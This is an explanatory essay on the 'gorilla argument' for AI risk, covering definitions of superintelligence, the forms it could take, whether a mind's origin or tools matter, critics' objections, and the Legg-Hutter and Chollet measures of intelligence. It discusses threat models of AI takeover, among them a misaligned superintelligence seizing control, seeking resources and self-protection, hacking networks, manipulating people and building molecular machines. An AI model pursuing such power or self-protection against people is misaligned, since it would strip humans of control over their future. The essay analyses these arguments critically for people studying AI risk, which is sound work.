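# Superintelligence as cognitive capability, and what intelligence gaps within and between species imply for AI risk

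## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

A superintelligence is a system, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all the cognitive tasks that matter. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about such systems since the mid-twentieth century, and much of the worry about them comes from a comparison with other animals. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival as a species now depends mostly on what people do. The usual explanation is that people think better than gorillas. If that is right, our survival might come to depend in the same way on what a mind far more capable than ours does. Writers on AI have given several versions of this argument, called the gorilla argument here, and they do not all mean the same thing by "intelligence" or "power".

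### Intelligence, power and goals

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that no other species could have built Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider or the Bingham Canyon mine. He attributes these achievements to a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, which he calls "intelligence". In his usage, a system is more intelligent than humans if it is better than them at these things. Cognitive capability is another name for the same idea, and means how well a system learns, reasons, plans, predicts and persuades. An intelligence gap is a difference in cognitive capability between two people, two groups, two species, or a person and a machine.

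Carlsmith deliberately avoids using "intelligence" to mean a general talent for achieving objectives, though many others use it that way. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) recounts how the field of AI settled on a definition of this kind, under which a machine's intelligence depends on how well we can expect its behaviour to serve its goals. He then defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". With these definitions, the step from intelligence to power is very short, because they already contain most of the connection between the two.

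A commenter raised this problem about *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do.) Ngo had described intelligence as doing well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, which he meant as a rewording of Shane Legg's standard definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The commenter objected that Legg's version makes being smarter good for an agent by definition, when we would rather find out whether it is. The objection seems right, at least for present purposes. On Carlsmith's usage, "more intelligent minds gain more power" is a claim about the world that evidence could support or refute.

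A car journey illustrates the difference between capability, goals and power. Capability is how well the driver steers, reads the traffic and picks a route. The goal is the address. Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one aims at, including against opposition. Here, it is the driver's ability to reach the address, which depends on fuel and open roads as well as driving. A superb driver with an empty tank has less power to get there than a mediocre driver with a police escort. Capability is also distinct from goals. Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* points out that making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to refuse addresses that are divisible by 17. The general version of this point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could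 in principle go with almost any final goal.

### What would count as superintelligence

The first definition of superintelligence that people still quote comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good still thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

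Most writers now use Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" excludes a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else. "Intellect" is broader than Good's "machine", so an enhanced brain or a very well-run organisation could also qualify if it performed well enough. Bostrom does not say which humans the system has to exceed. The definition at the head of this section follows Good, who required it to exceed even the cleverest.

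*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, gives a third definition. It describes artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". This is much stronger than the first two definitions, because a system that surpasses humans in military capacity already has much of the power that the gorilla argument is supposed to derive from the system's thinking. Anyone who starts from MIRI's definition therefore has less to prove, but has to imagine a more capable system.

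Bostrom also distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take. In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on his book, explains them by comparing bakers. One baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

The first of these, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind can do, only much faster. The outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, and Bostrom suggests it might cope by being very small or living in a virtual environment.

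Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Leo and Pablo's wiki entry *Collective superintelligence*, which follows Bostrom's text, requires that the whole vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Adding members or organising them better can improve a collective, which does best on work that divides into parallel parts. Grace gives looking up a fact on the internet as an example of work that doesn't divide well. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

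Quality superintelligence is the hardest to picture. Such a system is at least as fast as a human mind, but its main advantage is that it can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom explains this by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive ability with people who lack it, so the definition already relies on the animal comparison. A gorilla that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still be unable to draft a contract, as would a group of a thousand gorillas.

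The three forms differ in what they could do directly, but Bostrom thinks the difference matters less in the long run, since any one of them could develop the others. Writers also mix the forms freely. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. At that rate, the nation would do nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. This example combines speed and number, with no quality advantage over the best human scientists.

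By early December 2026, AI systems were ahead of the best humans at some cognitive tasks and behind them at others. Russell expected no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence, because its abilities vary so much from one kind of thinking to another. MIRI also expected AI that is still weak to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". Such a system is not superintelligent on Good's definition or Bostrom's, however good it is at its best tasks. AI can overtake humans quickly at a particular task, though. MIRI notes that AI took about a year to go from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest, and that a single program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and could outplay every human after three days.

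### The gorilla argument in its main versions

Turing stated the conclusion in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, which Russell quotes. He predicted that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He made no comparison with animals. Bostrom added one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains", and that our species owes its dominant position to what those brains can do. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend in the same way on what the machines did.

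Gorillas are a striking case partly because they are so closely related to us. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, notes that the two lineages split around ten million years ago, by pure chance, and that gorillas and humans share almost 98% of their genes. The gorillas' ancestors had no say in this, but Bostrom thinks humans are better placed in one respect, because we get to make the first move.

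In both Bostrom's and Ngo's accounts, human intelligence came first and produced the tools and institutions that gave humans control over other species. Nobody in this literature thinks that individual humans outwitted individual gorillas. Bostrom argues that humans are far better than other species at thinking abstractly, communicating complex thoughts and accumulating information over generations. Those abilities produced better technology, then agriculture, and then dense populations in which ideas spread quickly and some people could specialise. Ngo's account is shorter: intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and control follows from those. The claim that intelligence came first is open to dispute, and Carlsmith, who calls the chimpanzee version of the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", is among those who doubt that it is the whole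 explanation.

The versions differ most in what they conclude. Russell named the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and in his 2022 essay he puts it as a conundrum. Our intelligence gives us power over other species, and we are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence. So we have to find a way to keep power permanently over machines much more powerful than we are. Russell treats this as a problem that he thinks can be solved, though not while engineers keep building machines that pursue fixed objectives. He wrote bluntly about the weaker side's position in the 2019 article, saying that chimpanzees and other species "survive only because we deign to allow it".

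Ngo lays out the steps of his "second species" argument more explicitly. He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that we will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will be misaligned (aimed at outcomes we would not want), and that they will gain control of humanity's future as a result. Humanity would then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

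In the conclusion to the series, Ngo ranks the steps by how confident he is in each, given the ones before it. He is most confident that we will build such systems, then that misaligned ones would take control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would have large-scale goals at all. He is therefore more confident in the step from superior intelligence to control than in the steps about the systems' goals, because he thinks intelligence alone did not make humans successful. We also had a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", he says, and a machine might or might not have anything similar.

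MIRI has no such reservations. It argues that intelligence is not capped at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals nobody intended, and that the expected result of building one with anything like current methods is human extinction. The AI would not need to hate people. MIRI argues that it would be enough for it to behave "like a new intelligent species that is indifferent to human life", just as people who put up a building give no thought to the crabgrass on the site. The institute's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in. In the same document, MIRI warns against relying too much on analogies, and its argument about who would win a conflict compares armies rather than species. It argues that a 21st-century military would easily defeat an 11th-century one because of its technology, and that a mind that does centuries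 of research in weeks would have a similar advantage over us.

The claim about the gap is separate from the claim about goals, and people in the public debate do not always make both. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used several language models together to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, had said about the risks of AI. It turned each opinion into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, then grouped chains that relied on the same causal story. The revised version of September 2026, which covers 493 episodes, has separate entries for the two claims. In the more common one, a superintelligence with the wrong goals displaces humanity (14 chains from 12 speakers). The other is titled "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable" (6 chains from 4 speakers). In that argument, AI passes the human level, and because a vastly more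 intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, humans cannot control it, bargain with it or contest what it does. These small counts from one podcast's guests don't show how many people hold either view, but they do show that some speakers rest their case on the gap itself.

### Four premises

Stripped of what is peculiar to each author, the argument comes to this:

1. Humans control other species mainly because of their cognitive abilities.
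2. Minds far more capable than humans are possible, whatever they are made of.
3. A comparable gap above humans would bring a comparable advantage in power.
4. Whoever holds that advantage decides the outcome, so humanity's prospects would depend on its goals.

Premise 1 is a claim about history, and its key word is "mainly". Everyone agrees that thinking played some part, but the argument requires it to be the chief cause, or at least to have produced the other causes, as in Bostrom's account of technology and population.

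Premise 2 concerns only whether such a mind is possible, not whether, when or how anyone will build one. Bostrom likewise says only what would follow if machine brains came to surpass ours.

The analogy depends on premise 3, in which the word "comparable" is vague. Nobody has a unit for measuring the gap between gorillas and humans, or for identifying an equal gap above humans. Speed and number can at least be multiplied by ten, but as Grace remarks, it is not obvious what multiplying quality by a factor would mean. On the other hand, premise 3 does not depend entirely on premise 1. If humans overtook gorillas for some quite different reason, MIRI's comparison of armies and the podcast guests' point about predicting and exploiting a weaker mind would still apply, though the argument would be less vivid without the gorillas. If premise 3 is true, one can also expect a superintelligence to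 be powerful without knowing which weapons or methods it would use, much as a gorilla could have been right to fear humans without knowing what a rifle was.

Premise 4 is conditional and does not specify whether the goals would be good or bad. People can therefore accept all four premises whether they expect a superintelligence to be kind or to kill everyone. They differ over Ngo's second and third claims, about agency and misalignment, which the gorilla argument does not include. The argument does assume that the advantage would be large enough to decide the outcome whatever the weaker side did, including whatever humans had done with the first move.

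## Why neither the origin of a mind nor its tools is supposed to matter

Two further claims let people make the gorilla argument without describing the machine in detail. The origin claim is that it does not matter how a superintelligent mind comes about or what it is made of. The means claim is that we can expect a superintelligence to be powerful without knowing which technologies it would use. Writers often conflate the two, perhaps because both let us skip questions we would normally ask. But someone could agree that a superintelligent computer and a superintelligent cyborg would be equally capable thinkers and still doubt that either could overpower anyone.

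### Many routes to a superhuman mind

AI is only one of the ways people have imagined getting a mind better than ours. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own. A large computer network might do so together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge called the arrival of such minds the Singularity because he thought our models of the future would stop working at that point.

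Vinge took the variety of routes as another reason to be confident that one would succeed. But as he said, three of the four depended largely on better computer hardware, so they are less independent than this suggests. He also guessed that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. So far, AI has advanced much further than amplification.

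*What is the Singularity?* (2010), published by the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), defines the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", whichever technology is used. It lists AI, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, other biological enhancement, and the scanning and emulation of brains as technologies that could achieve this. One mind significantly beyond the human range would be enough, even if it did not think a million times faster than we do or repeatedly improve itself.

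In a mailing-list *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) likewise left open whether a superintelligence would run on a digital computer, a network, or a human brain with extra circuitry. His 2014 book describes five paths: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a reader's summary in diagrams, Bostrom thinks interfaces are unlikely to yield superintelligence, while biological enhancement might yield a weak form of it. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he says that machines would still overtake enhanced people, and would do so sooner because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

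Other writers define the Singularity by the pace of technology. Smart (2001), in an introduction also called *What is the Singularity?*, described a time when technological change becomes effectively instantaneous to biological humans. He put it 20 to 140 years away, depending on the forecaster. The website Explaining the Future contrasts the Singularity Institute's definition with this broader usage, which both the website and Singularity University, an organisation that promotes new technologies, follow.

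Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, complained in a blog post for MIRI (2007) that people were combining these ideas, and pointed out that their strong forms contradict each other. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Anyone who extends that curve smoothly to 2099 assumes that the arrival of minds smarter than ours will not change the pace of progress.

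If the Singularity is defined by the pace of change, a world with astonishing technology but no mind above the human level could count as one. The gorilla argument would not apply to such a world, which Vinge thought would merely have "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

### The brain as hardware

The origin claim also requires that minds could run on something other than neurons, and run better. The usual evidence is a comparison of the brain and a computer as hardware. *What is the Singularity?* gives figures for firing rate, signal speed and number of neurons in this table.

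| | Human brain | Computer hardware | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second in one component | up to about 200 | about 2 billion (2 GHz) | 10 million |
| Speed of signals | up to 150 metres per second | up to 300 million metres per second | 2 million |
| Power | about 20 watts | hundreds of megawatts for a large AI data centre | 10 million or more |
| Size | about 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | as many chips as people can pay for and cool | no fixed limit |

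From the first two rows, the institute concluded that it should be physically possible to think at least a million times faster than a human. A year of thought would then take 31 seconds, and all the time from Socrates to the present would pass in under 22 hours. (MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* makes the gain even bigger, by crediting a mind at a million times human speed with 31 years of thinking per second. That is a slip. It would take a billionfold speed-up, and a million times gives about twelve days.)

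This conclusion does not follow from the ratios alone, because a tick of a processor is not equivalent to a thought. The brain makes up for slow components by using a huge number of them at once. It has a hundred trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), each carrying up to 200 signals per second, so a computer might have to handle about 2 × 10^16 events per second to keep up with it, and 2 × 10^22 to run the same brain a million times faster. The true figure could be much lower, since most neurons fire well below their maximum rate, or much higher, if each neuron does complicated work internally. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop where a minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority pointed to research that, if right, could have meant those computers fell short by a factor of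 ten billion.

The institute also described chip speeds as still increasing exponentially, but they stopped doing so in the mid-2000s, and ordinary processors still run at a few gigahertz. Most later growth in computing power came from using more processors in parallel. How fast an artificial mind could think therefore depends on the total computing power available and how efficiently the software uses it, and clock rate is a poor measure of either.

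The brain's size and power limits make a stronger argument that better minds are possible, although it doesn't help us design one. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the institute calculated that the two species differ genetically by at most twelve million bytes of information. If changes this modest could make an ape's brain capable of physics, it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at the best mind physically possible, especially since that mind had to fit in a skull and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb.

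The figures also measure only speed and quantity. Vinge called a mind that only thinks faster than ours "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. The institute likewise thought that better minds mattered more than faster ones, but admitted that better minds are much harder to discuss. So the hardware comparison supports speed and collective superintelligence fairly directly, while the evidence for quality superintelligence is mostly that evolution has produced qualitatively better minds before.

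Some critics think the comparison is irrelevant because a computer could not have a mind. MIRI replies in its FAQ that the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block are arguing about consciousness and understanding, which a machine may not need to solve problems better than people. This seems right. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose pose a more direct challenge because they argued that computation cannot reproduce human cognitive abilities. MIRI answers that a superintelligence need not be a conventional computer. The list of cognitive tasks that only humans can do is also far shorter than it was when Dreyfus and Penrose were writing.

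### Four cases

To test the claim about origin, suppose first that genetic engineering produces a person who greatly exceeds the best living thinkers at nearly everything. Animal research offers a little evidence that such changes are possible. MIRI cites mice that remembered better than any others after researchers made them over-express a gene called NR2B. The enhanced person would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. But there would be only one of them, they would need about twenty years to grow up, and they would still think at the speed of neurons. They would have to wait another generation for colleagues of the same ability.

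The enhanced person would also have human motives, which Vinge did not find reassuring. He wrote that millions of years of evolution have made us see competition "in a deadly light", and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign. One of his reviewers worried that enhanced individuals would become a rather sinister elite.

A brain emulation starts from the same human mind. In Bostrom's description, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them through microscopes. Software would then reconstruct the map of connections, combine it with models of how each type of neuron works, and run the result on a powerful computer. Unlike with the enhanced person, the owners of this new mind could copy it as quickly as a file, so one gifted chemist could become ten thousand, and they could run it faster by buying more hardware. A sufficiently faithful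 emulation would keep the original person's beliefs, desires and personality. Bostrom thinks a cruder method would probably arrive first and produce a distorted, roughly human mind.

An AI model shares the advantages in copying and speed, and is easier to edit. Its developers can retrain it, test the change on one copy and go back to the previous version if they dislike the result. But they cannot count on it having human motives. MIRI argues that, emulations aside, there is no reason to expect a superintelligent machine to be motivated as humans are, since human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. This may be too strong for language models, which learn from a great deal of human writing and pick up at least the outward form of human concerns, though it is unclear how deep the resemblance goes.

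Of these examples, only the large company already exists. A company can design an airliner, which no single person could do, and it can work on thousands of problems at once. But existing companies fall short of Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, and on a problem that does not divide into parts, a company is about as good as its best employee. Its managers can reorganise it only slowly, and to copy it they have to hire and train a second workforce. Employees also have their own interests. They go home in the evening, and they sometimes leak documents or refuse to do what the managers want. A company staffed by a million copies of one AI model might not have most of these limits.

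The cases suggest that the origin claim is correct about what counts as superintelligence, because the definitions refer only to performance. It is less accurate about power, because two minds that score equally well on every test could differ enormously in what they achieve if one can copy itself to make a million workers by next week. Treating speed and number as part of cognitive capability, as Bostrom does in his three forms of superintelligence, would rescue the claim, but then an enhanced human and an AI model are no longer equally capable, and the AI is the one to worry about. The claim fails as a guide to what a mind would want. An emulation of a kind person and an AI with accidental goals might have the same abilities but use them very differently, and according to premise 4 of the gorilla argument, our prospects would depend on how such a mind used its abilities.

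### Predicting the win but not the moves

The means claim has to overcome an obvious difficulty. Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge's school the view that predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what a superhuman mind would do, so it seems strange to be confident that such a mind would be powerful.

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains what he means when he says that Garry Kasparov, then the most famous chess player in the world, is better than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their moves apart, so in any given position he would guess the same next move for both. His belief still has content because he expects a game between them to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The better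 he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a win rather than a draw or a loss. The result of a single game can therefore be evidence against his belief.

He gives a second example. A friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict whether the car will turn left or right next, but you can predict that it will end up at the airport, and you would predict the same if your friend lived on the other side of town. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get you there. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, repeat the argument with Stockfish 17, a chess program that no human can beat, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the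 harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it is steering towards.

If this is right, it explains the role of exotic technology in the literature. Yudkowsky once imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, and receives by post proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds other machines until the AI fully controls matter at the molecular scale. Stories like this are illustrations, but readers often mistake them for the argument and think they have refuted it when they find the chemistry doubtful. In a piece for the online magazine Edge, Bostrom lists molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology, weapons of all kinds and self-replicating space probes as things a superintelligence could develop quickly. These technologies would result from its intelligence, so the argument doesn't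 depend on any particular one. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same line in *Resources for Chapter 6*, where they discuss technologies that an advanced AI "might realistically develop". Showing that one of these technologies is unworkable is like showing that one of Kasparov's likely openings is unsound, which gives very little reason to expect him to lose.

This defence has limits. Each time a promising route to power turns out to be closed, it becomes less likely that any route exists, even if no single failure refutes the claim. Writers who call the technology an illustration also sometimes rely on its details elsewhere. MIRI's FAQ states that a superintelligence would hack networks, invent new technologies and manipulate people "at a speed much faster than humans can respond to". This claim about means needs evidence about how quickly a mind can get things done in a physical world where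 experiments take time.

### What the critics ask for

The writer David Chapman, who has a background in AI research, makes the most direct objection in his book *Better without AI*. He complains that writers on AI risk assume superintelligence will bring superpowers, but rarely discuss what these powers would be or how they would work, and never in detail. He thinks the comparison with chimpanzees does not help, partly because humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for most of their history. He adds that we mostly don't know what role intelligence plays in the development of science and technology.

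In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), the essayist Mike Brock objects to the same gap in podcasts about AI. He says the gorilla analogy gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities would make us helpless. Speakers would have to identify what the machine can accomplish and then explain how its accomplishments become power over people who may oppose it. He thinks they skip these steps by sliding from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and from there to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing".

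Defenders of the means claim will answer that Chapman and Brock are asking to know the specific moves in advance. A club player facing Stockfish cannot say which piece he will lose first, but that is no reason for him to feel safe. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a detailed plan of the takeover before taking the risk seriously, but it does not fully answer either critic. Chapman can reply that the club player knows he is playing chess, where skill decides almost everything, whereas intelligence gives no advantage in roulette. If we don't know how much of technological and political success comes from thinking, we don't know which of these games a conflict with a superintelligence would resemble.

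Brock's demand for a link between accomplishment and power is reasonable too, and one of his own examples shows how much that link has to explain. He imagines a system that is exceptionally good at selling people things they do not need, to distinguish commercial success from human benefit. Such a system would make a great deal of money. To turn that money into power over people who object, it would have to control the accounts, spend from them without anyone's permission, and buy something that courts, police or armies could not take away. Perhaps a superintelligence could manage all of this. MIRI rightly replies to the old saying that intelligence is no match for a gun or a lot of money by pointing out that intelligence produced both, but inventing firearms did not give the inventors power over the people who bought them.

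Brock also believes that we cannot adequately understand intelligence if we ignore conscious involvement in the world. This objection carries less weight here, because the gorilla argument requires only a kind of power that he accepts software can have. He agrees that a system can select actions that lead to an outcome without experiencing any concern for it, and that connecting such software to important systems can do real damage.

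A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, starts from a less hostile position but reaches a similar conclusion. According to the review, the book leaves three questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### What the chess argument needs

We can predict a win for Kasparov because we know three things about chess that we may not know about a superintelligence.

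Predicting the outcome depends partly on knowing the player's goal. Kasparov wants checkmate, and a friend driving you to the airport wants you to catch your flight. If your friend secretly wanted to show you the harbour, good driving would get you to the harbour. If nobody knows an AI's goals, we can use this argument to predict only that the AI will get whatever it is after, which might be harmless. MIRI tries to fill this gap by arguing that resources and self-protection are useful for almost any goal, so we can predict some of what a superintelligence would pursue without knowing its final aim. That is a separate argument about goals, which the chess example doesn't support.

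We also know the rules of chess. Both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, and neither may add a queen or act outside the game. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines how far the chess analogy holds for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against an earlier version of Stockfish. It reliably and easily beats grandmasters when the sides are equal, but it might not win from a disadvantage. Experts could also understand most of its moves. Outside chess, nobody knows all the moves that are allowed. This could favour a superintelligence, which might find moves we have never thought of, but it is equally possible that the winning move we assume exists does not.

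The stronger player can win without being perfect. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes positions that the best chess engines misjudge, in one case evaluating a drawn line as a win. Yet the chess engine Stockfish still beats every human. So an AI's making some foolish mistakes is not enough to show that it can't outperform humans.

Most importantly, chess players have a record of past results, which their Elo ratings summarise. Under the standard formula, a player who is *d* points ahead can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points. AlphaZero's estimated rating is about 3,500 and the best human players reach about 2,850, so the formula gives AlphaZero nearly 98% of the points. We can be confident in such forecasts because the higher-rated player usually won in thousands of past games, without which the claim that Stockfish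 is better at chess would be a guess.

No superintelligence has ever competed with humanity for control. Even if a system did brilliantly in tests of mathematics, engineering and persuasion, we would still have to infer that it would win such a struggle, which differs from any of the tests. People who make the means claim therefore rely on indirect evidence from what humans have done to other animals, what more intelligent people have achieved compared with others, and what AI has done in narrower contests. The chess argument can be no more convincing than that evidence.

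## Whether intelligence can be compared on a single scale

People who make the gorilla argument often talk as if a single number, like an Elo rating, could rank minds, with gorillas lowest, then humans, then superintelligent machines. If minds cannot be ranked at all, it is unclear what an "intelligence gap" would be.

The argument requires humans to rank above gorillas in intelligence and a superintelligence to rank above humans. Neither comparison requires a number, or a complete ranking that settles whether an octopus is more intelligent than a crow. Premise 3 also requires the gap between a superintelligence and humans to be comparable in size to the gap between humans and gorillas. Some of Bostrom's analysis requires still more, because the differential equations in his book for the growth of intelligence only make sense if intelligence is a quantity that can grow at some rate.

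### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to define such a quantity comes from two AI researchers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned Legg's standard definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into an equation. They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Chess fits this pattern, as does almost any puzzle or test. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, and its universal intelligence is

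Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, represented as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity.

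Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A polynomial that also fits these four numbers gives 58 as the next, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

Suppose only two environments exist, a guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A is a generalist that scores 0.9 in the guessing game and 0.1 at chess. Agent B is a chess machine that scores 0.2 in the guessing game and 1.0 at chess.

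- Agent A: 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024 ≈ 0.113
- Agent B: 0.2/8 + 1.0/1,024 ≈ 0.026

Agent A scores more than four times as high, although it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial regularities outside chess.

If the reference machine instead has the rules of chess built in, chess takes 3 bits and the guessing game takes 10. Agent A's score then falls to about 0.013 and agent B's rises to about 0.125, so their order reverses even though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew about this problem, but expected that switching between simple reference machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Hutter later became more pessimistic. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that Legg-Hutter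 intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of machine.

The weight on simple environments has critics too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity as a basis for the measure.

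K also cannot be computed exactly, so nobody can calculate the score of a person or a gorilla. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms of the time, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. If people would not score much higher, the measure is a poor guide to whatever gave humans control over gorillas.

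### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that we should measure how efficiently a system learns, and that its current skill is a poor guide to this because developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But when the public could play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within a few days that reliably beat it.

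For a system that has to reach a set level of skill, Chollet's formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)].

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value we place on reaching that level. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, Pr(C) is the probability of that course, and the sum covers all such courses. P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had at the start. E is experience, the relevant new information it received in training. GD is generalisation difficulty, which measures how far the solution differs from what the system's starting state and training examples already provide. A system therefore scores well if it can turn a little knowledge and practice into skill at tasks unlike those it has practised.

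The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose system X starts with a huge library of built-in knowledge, so it does well immediately and earns 0.9 in both the guessing game and chess. System Y starts with very little knowledge and learns fast, but its early mistakes lower its reward, and it earns 0.6 in both. Legg and Hutter's measure ranks X higher, whichever reference machine we choose.

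For Chollet's measure, suppose that X and Y each reach the required skill on one task through a single course of training, so that only the final fraction, GD/(P + E), differs. X has P = 0.8, E = 0.1 and GD = 0.1, which gives 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Y has P = 0.1, E = 0.3 and GD = 0.6, which gives 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so Y is more than thirteen times as intelligent as X on this measure.

Neither result shows which system people should worry about. A library like X's could be dangerous no matter how its developers acquired it. But opponents in a real conflict do things that nobody anticipated in training, as OpenAI Five's opponents did, and learning quickly would help a system respond.

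Chollet's measure is also hard to apply to the two comparisons that the gorilla argument needs, gorillas with humans and humans with a superintelligence. He holds that a fair comparison requires systems that can learn the same tasks to the same level, from similar built-in knowledge. Gorillas can't learn most human tasks, and a quality superintelligence would, by definition, do things that people in practice cannot. Comparing each pair only on the tasks they share would leave out most of what is supposed to separate them. The shared tasks can also be a poor test of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which put Chollet's definition into practice with abstract puzzles, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle more than general intelligence.

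### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

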